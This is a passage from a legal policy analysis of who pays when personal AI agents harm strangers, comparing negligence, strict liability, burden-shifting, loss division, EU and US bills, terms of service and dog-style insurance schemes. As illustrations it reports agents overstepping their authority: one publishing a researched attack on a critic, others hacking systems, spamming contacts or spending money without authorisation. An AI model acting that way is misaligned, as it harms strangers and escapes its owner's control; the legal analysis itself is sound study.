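Ramakrishnan also thinks that scholars exaggerate what negligence leaves out. Gabriel Weil, who supports strict liability for developers of advanced AI, argues that negligence covers only the precautions people take, not their decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, and quotes the House of Lords judge Lord Reid, who said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". A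 court could similarly decide that nobody should have given a combative, unsupervised agent a public blog. Negligence can therefore cover an owner's most reckless decisions about using an agent, but it is unlikely to cover everyday ones. Ramakrishnan's own example suggests this limit, since few judges would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can weaken the incentive to take care when the defendant cannot pay in full. This argument applies more strongly to private owners than to companies. Suppose the skilled owner in the example has only $10,000. Under strict liability, the review reduces their expected payment from $200 to $100, which saves less than the $150 the review costs. Under negligence, it reduces the payment from $200 to nothing, so they carry it out.

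Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes across-the-board strict liability for AI harms because an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Henderson also thinks that negligence and product liability have worked for new technologies before, and that legislatures can write specific statutes for potentially catastrophic uses. Henderson sees no theory of tort law that would justify a separate system for AI harms.

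The point about treadmills is a persuasive objection to a single rule for all AI, but not to strict liability for some AI. Negligence also treats similar mistakes differently. Someone who employs a human assistant must pay for the assistant's careless mistakes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If they replace the assistant with an agent, English law requires them to pay only for their own carelessness. It is hard to see why this switch should leave the victim worse off.

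Other recent proposals vary the liability rule with the risk. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would decide whether strict liability suits a product or service based on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails that test because the remaining risk is that markets fall, which the adviser cannot control. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also propose different approaches for different AI harms, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether tort law can manage so many at once.

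| Author | Preferred rule | Whom it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Vladeck | Strict liability for untraceable failures of autonomous machines | Manufacturers |
| Lior | Liability like an employer's, without personal fault | Whoever had most control: developer, operator or owner |
| Herbosch | Strict liability for developers, with exceptions; negligence for deployers, stricter as they understand more | Developers, business users and private users |
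| Ramakrishnan | Negligence, with help for victims after an obvious malfunction | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Henderson | Existing rules, with specific statutes for catastrophic risks | People and companies responsible for AI generally |
| Logue | Strict liability only where the remaining risk suits it | Companies |

American law made balloonists strictly liable for crashing into somebody's yard, but railways liable only for negligence, because trains were more predictable. netwars' *The railway and the balloon* reports that Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo asked at the We Robot conference which of the two AI resembles. A personal agent may be unpredictable to its owner, who sees only one, but predictable to a developer who collects reports from thousands of copies. Applying the same test would then make owners strictly liable and developers liable only for negligence, the opposite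 of what Herbosch proposes. Predictability alone is therefore a poor guide, and it also matters who can reduce the risk.

### Three middle options

The untrained owner in the example is the hardest case, because they were not careless but their agent still leaves strangers with an expected loss of $400. A legislature that doesn't want either the owner or the strangers to bear the whole loss has several options.

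#### Strict liability after a known failure

An owner could be liable only for negligence at first, then strictly liable once they knew, or should have known, that the same version of their agent had caused the same kind of harm. This applies the known-propensity rule to software. Its advantage is that strict liability begins when the owner can choose whether to install a fix, disconnect an account, switch the agent off, or keep using it and pay for any harm it causes.

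The weakness is that the first victim gets nothing without proving the owner was careless, and a single software fault may create many first victims at once. If a faulty update makes 500 agents send false accusations on the same night, none of their owners will have been warned. Developers might also send owners constant vague warnings to shift liability onto them. A warning should therefore count only if it describes a particular failure and what the owner should do about it.

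#### Making the owner prove that they took care

Swiss law already requires an animal's keeper to prove that they took care, and a legislature could require the same of agents' owners. The owner knows what they told the agent and which accounts they connected, while the victim may know only that an unpleasant message arrived. Herbosch expects a reversed burden of proof to encourage developers and deployers to keep good records, because they would need the records in court. The European Union considered a proposal to ease the burden of proof for victims of AI but did not adopt it.

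Ramakrishnan suggests two versions for developers. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or clearly failed to perform safely, a court could let the jury infer that the developer was negligent or, more strongly, require the developer to prove otherwise. The inference is weaker against an owner, because an agent's theft is some evidence of how its developer trained and tested it, but much less evidence about the person who downloaded it. The better reason for shifting the burden of proof to owners is that they hold the evidence.

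An untrained owner would need to know in advance what they had to prove. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* proposes predetermined standards of care for end-users as well as designers and operators. For anyone who met them, the ordinary rules would apply, and the victim would have to prove fault. For private owners, the standards could be basic precautions that need no technical training. The developer should have to supply any records that only it holds, because owners of hosted agents could otherwise lose for lack of evidence.

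Reversing the burden helps when nobody knows what the owner did. In the example, though, the victim would still bear the $400, because the untrained owner can show that the review would have cost $150 and saved $40.

#### Strict liability for high-risk access

A legislature could also make owners strictly liable only when they give an agent particularly dangerous powers. Someone whose agent sorts photographs would still be liable only for negligence. This answers Henderson's objection about treadmills and, like the law on wild animals, lets people know in advance what they would be liable for.

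Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw such a line for a model's capabilities. The ability to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid is plainly dangerous, but the ability to find faults in code is harder to classify. Permissions are easier to draw a line around, since records usually show whether an agent had a password. But an agent with access to an email account can often use it to reset the passwords for other accounts. The law should therefore consider what an agent could reach, not only what its owner meant to connect it to.

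Strict liability would be better tied to three powers that endanger strangers: handling other people's money, changing their systems and publishing claims about them. Owners would be strictly liable for harm done through these powers when the agent can use them without a person's approval. A rule based on access to money would be too broad, because an agent with its owner's bank login mainly endangers its owner. It would also be too narrow, because an agent can harm strangers without such access, as MJ Rathbun did when it attacked Shambaugh.

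Owners could then avoid strict liability by choosing software that blocks such actions until they approve them, though they would still be liable for careless approvals. This rule seems reasonable for an agent that publishes once a week, because the participants in Yan's experiment who approved each action were good at stopping publication. It would not work for an agent that asks permission fifty times a day, because people asked that often soon approve almost everything. The owner of such an agent should remain strictly liable, which would give them a reason to choose one that asks less often or does less.

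## Dividing the loss between owner, developer and victim

An owner who is liable for harm caused by an agent may not be the only one at fault. The developer may have left out a safeguard, or the victim may have ignored an obvious warning. A court must decide how much of the loss each should bear. It must also decide whom the victim can collect from, which matters most when the owner or developer has no money or can't be found.

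### Collecting from one defendant or from each

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all their damages from any one defendant. That defendant can then claim contribution from the others for their shares. In England, judges set the shares under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 at whatever is just and equitable given each party's responsibility.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the victim bears any share that can't be collected. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as lost income, but usually only severally liable for losses such as pain or injury to reputation. Someone defamed by an agent in California might therefore have to pursue the owner and the developer separately for much of the damage.

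A legislature can also choose one party to pay the victim in full and leave that party to recover from the others. The victim then doesn't have to wait while the defendants argue about their shares.

Suppose an agent causes a stranger a $20,000 loss, and a court finds the owner 40% responsible, the developer 50% and the victim 10%. The victim bears $2,000 under every method and has $18,000 to collect.

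| Method | Everyone can pay | Nobody can find the owner | The developer is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $8,000 from the owner and $10,000 from the developer | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $18,000 from either | $18,000 from the developer | $18,000 from the owner |
| Owner pays first | $18,000 from the owner, who recovers $10,000 | Nothing | $18,000 from the owner, who recovers nothing |
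| Developer pays first | $18,000 from the developer, who recovers $8,000 | $18,000 from the developer, who recovers nothing | Nothing |

Joint liability protects the victim best, but a private owner might have to pay $18,000 for a loss that was mostly somebody else's fault. One compromise is to make the developer jointly liable for the whole loss and the private owner liable only for their own share, provided that the developer is solvent and within the court's reach. An owner who chose software without such a developer would remain liable for the full $18,000. That seems fair because the victim had no say in the choice, and it would give owners a reason to prefer agents from developers who can pay.

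An owner's final share of the loss can also differ from what they first owe the victim. Suppose a careful owner is strictly liable because their agent could publish without approval, and the harm came from a bug the developer had known about for months. The victim should still be able to collect from the owner, but the owner should get most or all of the money back from the developer.

### Custody of structure and custody of behaviour

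French courts have a useful way of dividing losses between a maker and a user. French law makes whoever has custody of a thing liable for the harm it does, much as it does with animals, but judges sometimes split that custody in two. The manufacturer keeps custody of the thing's structure (its internal make-up), while the person holding it has custody of its behaviour (how they use it). The distinction is usually traced to a 1956 decision of the Cour de cassation about an oxygen cylinder that exploded during delivery. The court held that judges could not find the carriers liable just for possessing the cylinder, without also asking whether they could monitor and control everything inside it.

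An AI agent's structure would be its model, code and default settings. Its behaviour would be its task, its permissions, its owner's instructions and how long it runs unattended. The developer bears the loss if the agent leaks passwords because of a bug in its email tool, and the owner bears it if the agent spams strangers because the owner told it to find customers by any means.

The loss from MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh is harder to divide. The line "Don't stand down" was in a file that both the owner and the agent could edit, while the readiness to research a stranger and publish an attack presumably came from the model. Because the owner used several companies' models, Shambaugh would also have to find out which company's model wrote the post before he could sue the developer.

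An expert can rerun an agent, which provides evidence that isn't available in a dog case. Suppose the agent attacks a critic in 50 of 1,000 trials with the owner's instructions and in 10 of 1,000 with the default ones. About a fifth of the risk would then have existed without the owner's instructions, so 20% would be a sensible starting point for the developer's share. A court might raise that share if a small, foreseeable change to the instructions made the agent five times as likely to attack. The test requires both the model and the owner's instructions, so the developer should have to preserve the model, and the owner the instructions, once somebody complains.

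### What juries and Parliament have done about driving

Courts already divide losses between drivers who were supposed to be supervising and the companies whose software was helping them drive. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

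In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had settled separately. Tesla blamed McGee and said it would appeal. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

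The jury evidently thought that McGee and Tesla were both at fault, McGee for his inattention and Tesla for a flaw in Autopilot. An owner who approves an agent's requests without reading them is in a similar position to McGee. But McGee broke a rule that every driver knows. An agent's owner has no equally settled rule to follow, so a jury might assign the owner a smaller share of the blame. Most of what Tesla had to pay was punitive damages, which a court would award against a developer only for conduct much worse than an ordinary mistake.

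Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves the person in the driving seat of more responsibility. While a government-authorised self-driving car is driving itself, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator instead. The person must still be fit to drive and take over when the car properly signals them to.

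This immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation falls under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay the victim and then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. The policy can also let the insurer recover from an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

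The person in the seat gets this protection only after the state has approved the car and a company has accepted responsibility for it. No personal agent has an equivalent approval, so its owner has a much weaker case for immunity. A legislature could create such an approval for narrow tasks. If a developer certified an agent for restaurant bookings and accepted liability for its mistakes, an owner who kept to the approved settings could reasonably owe nothing.

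### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier generally stays under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring it under the new ones.

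The directive settles the problem that English law still has with software, by counting it as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or on a company's servers. If an agent lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and this causes damage that the directive covers, its manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness. Several provisions suit agents well:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of the manufacturer's evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
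- A court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.
- A manufacturer that still controls its product can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety.
- A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A developer whose security flaw let someone hijack an agent can't subtract the hijacker's share.

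When two companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly liable. It also stops manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to victims.

However, the directive covers a narrow range of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can't claim for data used professionally or property used only for work. Purely financial loss doesn't count, and neither does injury to reputation. Shambaugh therefore couldn't claim under the directive for the attack on his character unless it had caused him a medically recognised illness. A stranger might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs.

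The directive also excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who give away an agent program would not be liable, but a company that built the same program into a paid service could be liable for its defects, as could a company that sold access to a faulty model. Someone who runs a free program and a free model at home may have no manufacturer to sue if neither was released commercially.

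The directive doesn't make a private person liable merely for using an agent, so victims who sue owners must still rely on national law. A freelancer who substantially modified an agent and used it commercially might count as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who made the same changes for fun would not.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but governments often miss these deadlines. A judge deciding an early case should check the national statute and its starting date, because a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

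A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, including claims against users. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. For someone using AI privately, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. This distinction was sensible because it would have made it easier for victims to sue owners who tampered with their agents, but not owners who left the settings alone.

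Amid renewed calls for legislation, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. For now, victims in Europe will have a stronger claim against a developer for a broken arm than for an emptied business account, and their claim against an owner will depend on the country.

### Why the Trump administration wants no new liability law

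US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks support making developers pay, but argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

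Ordinary negligence rules already apply to owners and developers, and judges can adapt them without waiting for Congress. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised this flexibility at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 but also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for preventing such harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

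Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. Weil worries that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is a real danger where the law requires intent, as the main federal hacking statute does. But Weil's claim overstates the gap in tort law, because a careless owner or developer can be liable in negligence without intending any harm.

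### What the American bills would do to a private owner

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026, after several companies' agents had broken into other people's systems. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

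What an operator must have known matters most for private owners, and the published accounts differ on it. According to Roll Call, Hawley described liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly. 葉 describes liability for operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, so the first version could cover a hobbyist who gave an agent hacking tools after reading that it had misused them before. Hardly any private owner would meet the second standard, because it requires knowing that the agent will hack somebody. Lawmakers should settle this in the bill's text, because it determines whether the bill affects careless owners or only malicious ones.

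Either version would leave Shambaugh without a claim, since publishing insults isn't hacking. It is also unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, whereas LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that they planned to.

Ohm suggested at the same hearing that consumers should be able to sue both developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, and that both should be strictly liable if an attack led to death or serious physical injury (LaCasse). If "deployer" included private people, this would be much harsher on owners than the bill as Hawley described it, although strict liability would be limited to the gravest harms.

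#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

These accounts describe new liability for developers but not for owners. Owners would still benefit, since a victim who can sue a large company without proving fault has less reason to sue an individual. The developer might then seek a contribution from the owner. A final version should say when the developer can do so, because owners could otherwise end up paying even if the victim never made a claim against them.

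#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, comes closest to a full scheme for dividing losses between developers and owners. It covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so it would help victims whom the European directive leaves out. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and strictly liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

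The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use, so it covers private owners. A deployer is liable like a developer only if they make a "substantial modification" to the system or cause the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function or use. Using the system as its developer intended is neither substantial modification nor misuse.

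MJ Rathbun's owner would probably escape liability under these provisions. OpenClaw's developer invites users to write a personality file, so writing one is a change the developer anticipated, and letting an agent write code and blog posts is an ordinary use of it. The owner's failing was poor supervision, which the bill doesn't address. A victim relying on the bill alone would therefore have a better claim against an owner who rewrote an agent's code than against one who left the agent unsupervised for a week. A state negligence claim would probably survive, though, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

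Another provision of the bill is much worse for owners. If the developer can't be made to answer for the harm, for example because it is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. Someone who downloaded a model from a now-bankrupt start-up could therefore have to pay for a design defect they could neither see nor fix. They could seek reimbursement, including legal fees, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little. The provision resembles the rule suggested above for owners whose agents have no solvent developer, but it also applies when the developer was solvent at the time the owner chose its product. It would be fairer with an exception for owners who could not have expected the developer to disappear.

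When a solvent developer is before the court and the deployer has neither modified nor misused the system, the court must dismiss the deployer. If both are at fault, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss. A judge could read it as letting the victim in the example collect either $18,000 or only $10,000 from the developer.

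#### Other proposals

Weil would treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. Weil would also allow punitive damages after some smaller accidents, so that developers take account of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Strict developer liability would give the victim a solvent defendant and leave a private owner liable mainly for their own carelessness.

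Rhode Island lawmakers have considered another way to help victims, described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. Where a claim normally depends on the defendant's state of mind, their bill would presume that the AI had the required one unless the defendant proved otherwise. This could matter a great deal in defamation, where an American court may ask whether the publisher knew a statement was false. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, could truthfully answer that they had never read the post.

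The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A private owner who counted as a deployer would face a standard close to ordinary negligence.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would hold developers of the most powerful models strictly liable and exempt end users. But it applies only to catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so it would not affect the accidents that personal agents usually cause. The institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* covers smaller losses. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly liable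 for these, with final shares based on each one's actual contribution, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

| Measure | Effect on a private owner | Effect on the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | None for ordinary private use; national law applies | Strictly liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
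| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for hacking, if reckless or aware that it would happen | Liable for hacking without reasonable safeguards | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | No new liability reported | Liable even after taking reasonable care | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of an absent developer | Liable for careless design and poor warnings; strictly liable for dangerous defects | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; apparently not passed |
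| Trump America AI Act | Duty of care, if a deployer | Duty of care | Discussion draft |

### Objections to making developers pay

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in 2025 that software has driven much of America's recent growth partly because its makers are so hard to sue. He worried that broad tort liability could halt that growth. He also compared tort cases to a casino, in which only a few lucky people win large awards. Roll Call reports that many Republicans also say regulation could make the United States fall behind China.

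Ball defended only part of the current position. He asked whether users with no technical expertise should bear all the risks, including the risk of an attack they could not have foreseen. He considered a compromise that would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed industry standards. He also sketched an arrangement in which AI systems would negotiate a contract between the developer and each business customer, setting out who pays for what. In exchange, the developer would be shielded from tort claims.

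A reader replied that this misses the main problem, because an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball did suggest that the contracts could include compensation for third parties. But neither negotiating party would have much reason to be generous to a stranger, so a legislature would have to set the minimum compensation.

The objection about innovation is more persuasive for volunteers than for companies. A person who gives away an agent program earns nothing from it and can't spread the cost of lawsuits across millions of subscribers. Large developers can raise their prices, so that the people who benefit from agents pay for the harm the agents do. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) similarly argues that strict liability would move the risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues. Exempting developers from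 liability would also, in many cases, lose the cheapest safeguard, because only they can add it.

### How terms of service move the loss to the owner

Developers can protect themselves through the contract that customers accept when they install or sign up for an agent. Hyperdimensional explains that companies offer software "as is" and disclaim liability in long agreements that customers can't negotiate. Open-source licences contain similar disclaimers. Some commercial terms also make the customer indemnify the company, which means repaying it for claims by other people.

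These terms matter most directly when the owner suffers the loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent somebody's money without authorisation. A customer in that position faces whatever limits they agreed to. But a contract can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it, such as a stranger harmed by the agent.

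But terms of service can change who bears the loss in the end. In the $20,000 example, suppose the developer's terms cap its liability to the owner at $100. The victim collects $18,000 from the owner under joint liability. The owner then claims the developer's $10,000 share, but a court that enforces the cap awards only $100, so the owner bears $17,900. If the terms contain an indemnity instead, the victim might collect $18,000 from the developer, which could then demand all of it from the owner. Either way, the owner could bear all or nearly all of the $18,000, even though the court found the developer 50% responsible.

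The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability for harm caused by an AI system. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 already prevents businesses from enforcing unfair terms against consumers, and an indemnity that made a hobbyist pay for the developer's own defect could well count as unfair. Business customers can negotiate, so there is less reason to interfere with their contracts. For private owners, it would be enough to prevent developers from using their terms to reduce the share of the loss that a court has given them.

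Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act might also help owners recover money. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents covered by the bill would owe their users duties that include acting with ordinary care and avoiding foreseeable harm to them. An owner who had to compensate a stranger could argue that the payment was such a harm and that the provider should reimburse it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill therefore leaves open whether an owner is bound by terms the agent accepted on a shopping site.

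More than a billion people now use AI, so many victims will have already accepted terms from the developer of the agent that harmed them. In 2024, Disney argued that a man could not sue over his wife's death after a restaurant meal at its Florida resort, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. An AI company might make a similar argument against a victim who has an account for its chatbot. Courts should limit those terms to the person's own use of the service, since signing up for a chatbot has nothing to do with being harmed by a stranger's agent.

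### The victim's own share

Most common-law systems reduce a victim's damages if the victim was partly to blame. Under a 1945 statute, English courts reduce them by whatever amount they consider just and equitable. American rules vary by state. Some states let a victim who was 90% responsible recover the other 10%, but most refuse any compensation once the victim's share reaches or passes half. A few, including North Carolina, still bar most negligence claims if the victim was at fault at all. Chris Boyd, whose agent spammed random contacts, lives in North Carolina. If one of those contacts had carelessly replied with their bank details, that person might have recovered nothing from him in negligence.

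A rule that denies compensation to any victim who was partly at fault suits AI agents badly, because a small mistake by the victim can give the owner a complete defence. Reducing the award in proportion to the victim's fault is better, because the owner and the developer still pay for most of the harm they caused.

The case for greatly reducing a victim's damages is clearest when the victim was harmed by an agent they were trying to trick. If someone persuades a stranger's agent to delete its records and loses their own files in the process, they should bear most of that loss.

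Victims must also take reasonable steps to limit their losses once they know about the harm. Someone who learns that an agent has placed false orders in their name should tell the supplier promptly. Victims should not have to persuade the agent that it is wrong, or find its anonymous owner, before they can claim. Writing publicly to correct a false accusation, as Shambaugh did, should not reduce an award, even if it draws more attention to the accusation.

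Dividing the loss is harder when the victim also has an agent. Suppose a buyer's agent places a fraudulent order and the seller's agent ships the goods without checking. A court should hold the seller to the same standard of oversight as the buyer, and reduce the seller's award if the seller had let its agent approve large orders alone. If the seller's agent failed because of a defect that no untrained owner could have found, the award should stay the same, and the buyer should be able to seek a contribution from the developer of the seller's agent.

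## Making sure there is money to pay the victim

A court can order an owner to pay $1 million, but the victim will get very little of it if the owner has $5,000 and no insurance. Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof. Most dog owners couldn't pay a very large award themselves either, but many have household insurance that would pay it. It is much less clear that an insurer would pay for harm caused by an AI agent.

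### What liability means to someone who can't pay

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people treat a judgment larger than their assets as if it equaled their assets. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing strangers a $1 million loss. The strangers' expected loss is $1,000 a year, but an owner with $5,000 can lose only that much, so the owner's expected cost is $5 a year.

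Let x be the cost of the owner's precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident after taking them, L the loss and y the owner's assets. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x) · L, but a strictly liable owner without insurance considers only x + p(x) · y. The smaller the owner's assets are compared with the loss, the less care the owner takes.

Suppose a $50 precaution would halve the risk and so save strangers $500 a year. It would save this owner only $2.50 under strict liability, or $5 under negligence, where careful owners owe nothing. For the precaution to pay for itself, an owner would need more than $50,000 in assets under negligence, and more than $100,000 under strict liability.

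The model leaves out some reasons a person without savings might still worry about a lawsuit. Courts can often take part of a defendant's wages for years, and being sued is unpleasant. But bankruptcy cancels most debts for harm caused by carelessness, and a lawyer paid from the damages has little reason to take a case against someone who has no money.

Insurance would pay the victim, but this owner has almost no reason to buy it. Full coverage would cost at least $1,000 a year, and about $995 of that would pay for losses the victim would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that even people who dislike risk will go uninsured if their assets are low enough.

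### How insurance pays for dog bites

*Dog-Related Injury Claims on the Rise in 2025* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports that American insurers paid $1.86 billion on 28,450 dog-related injury claims in 2025, an average of $65,450 each. The number of claims rose by more than 25% in a year, though the average payment fell by 5.5%. The total comes to about $21 for each of the country's roughly 90 million pet dogs.

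Most of these dog owners are insured only because the cover comes with a homeowner's or renter's policy, which a mortgage lender or landlord may require. This largely avoids the problem of people who see no reason to buy liability insurance. Policies usually pay up to $100,000 or $300,000, and the owner is responsible for anything above the limit. The average claim fits within those limits, but a claim from someone who was maimed may exceed them.

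Some insurers refuse to cover certain dog breeds. NAIC (2024), the association of American state insurance regulators, reports that the evidence behind these breed lists is weak. Even vets often misidentify a dog's breed by sight, and a 2022 study found only a weak link between breed and behaviour. New York and Nevada restrict insurers' reliance on breed alone. Insurance Journal's *Dog Bite Claims Soar in Frequency and Cost* (2025) adds that Pennsylvania and Michigan stop insurers from refusing cover because of breed, and that Ohio requires owners of dogs classed as vicious to carry $100,000 of liability insurance.

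Seven of Germany's 16 states require insurance for every dog, according to Agila's *Übersicht zur Hundehaftpflichtversicherung in Deutschland* (2026), a table from a pet insurer. They are Berlin, Bremen, Hamburg, Lower Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia. Most of the others require it only for certain breeds or for dogs that have proved dangerous. North Rhine-Westphalia also requires it for any dog that is at least 40 cm tall or weighs at least 20 kg.

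Schleswig-Holstein may not belong among the seven, because the wording of its statute is that owners "soll" (should) insure. Whether this creates a legal duty depends on how one reads that word, according to a paper published by the state parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag. A legislature that wants insurance to be compulsory for agents should use the word "must" in its statute.

Section 6 of Bremen's *Bremisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden* (2025) requires dog owners to carry insurance of at least €500,000 for injuries and €250,000 for property damage. Visitors can't walk an uninsured dog there either. Lower Saxony's *Niedersächsisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden* (2011) sets the same minimum sums and also requires a microchip, an entry in a central register and a test of the owner's knowledge. Owners without insurance risk a fine of up to €10,000. The test costs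 about €200, according to the Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Bremisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden*, the explanatory paper for Bremen's bill.

Parts of Austria have similar rules. In Tyrol, keepers must prove to the authorities that a dog over three months old has liability cover, according to the legal database JUSLINE. Lower Austria has extended its requirement to ordinary dogs, according to a document from the federal chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt).

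German law also protects victims when an owner breaks the terms of a compulsory policy. Under section 117 of the Insurance Contract Act, as printed by the Deutscher Bundestag in 2007, an insurer that no longer owes the policyholder anything must still pay the injured third party. A law on insurance for AI agents would need the same protection. Otherwise, an owner who turned off a required safeguard could leave the victim with no insurer to claim from.

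### Whether household insurance covers an AI agent

According to AAA, which sells home insurance, most standard American household policies include liability cover that applies if the policyholder's dog injures someone or damages their property. The same cover might apply if an agent hired someone for an errand and this led to a physical injury. But agents usually cause other kinds of harm, and there is little evidence of how household insurers would treat those harms.

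- **Financial loss.** If an agent places a false order that costs a supplier $10,000, nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so a policy limited to injury and property damage probably wouldn't pay.
- **Defamation.** American insurers often sell this cover as an optional extra or as part of a larger "umbrella" policy. MJ Rathbun's owner might have needed one of these to have any insurance for the attack on Scott Shambaugh.
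- **Computer damage.** An insurer could argue that a stranger's deleted files are not tangible property. The claim would be stronger if an agent had ruined the computer itself.

Household policies also usually exclude business activities, so a freelancer whose agent sends invoices might not be covered. They usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended as well. This exclusion should not apply merely because the agent seemed to act deliberately, but an insurer might well dispute that.

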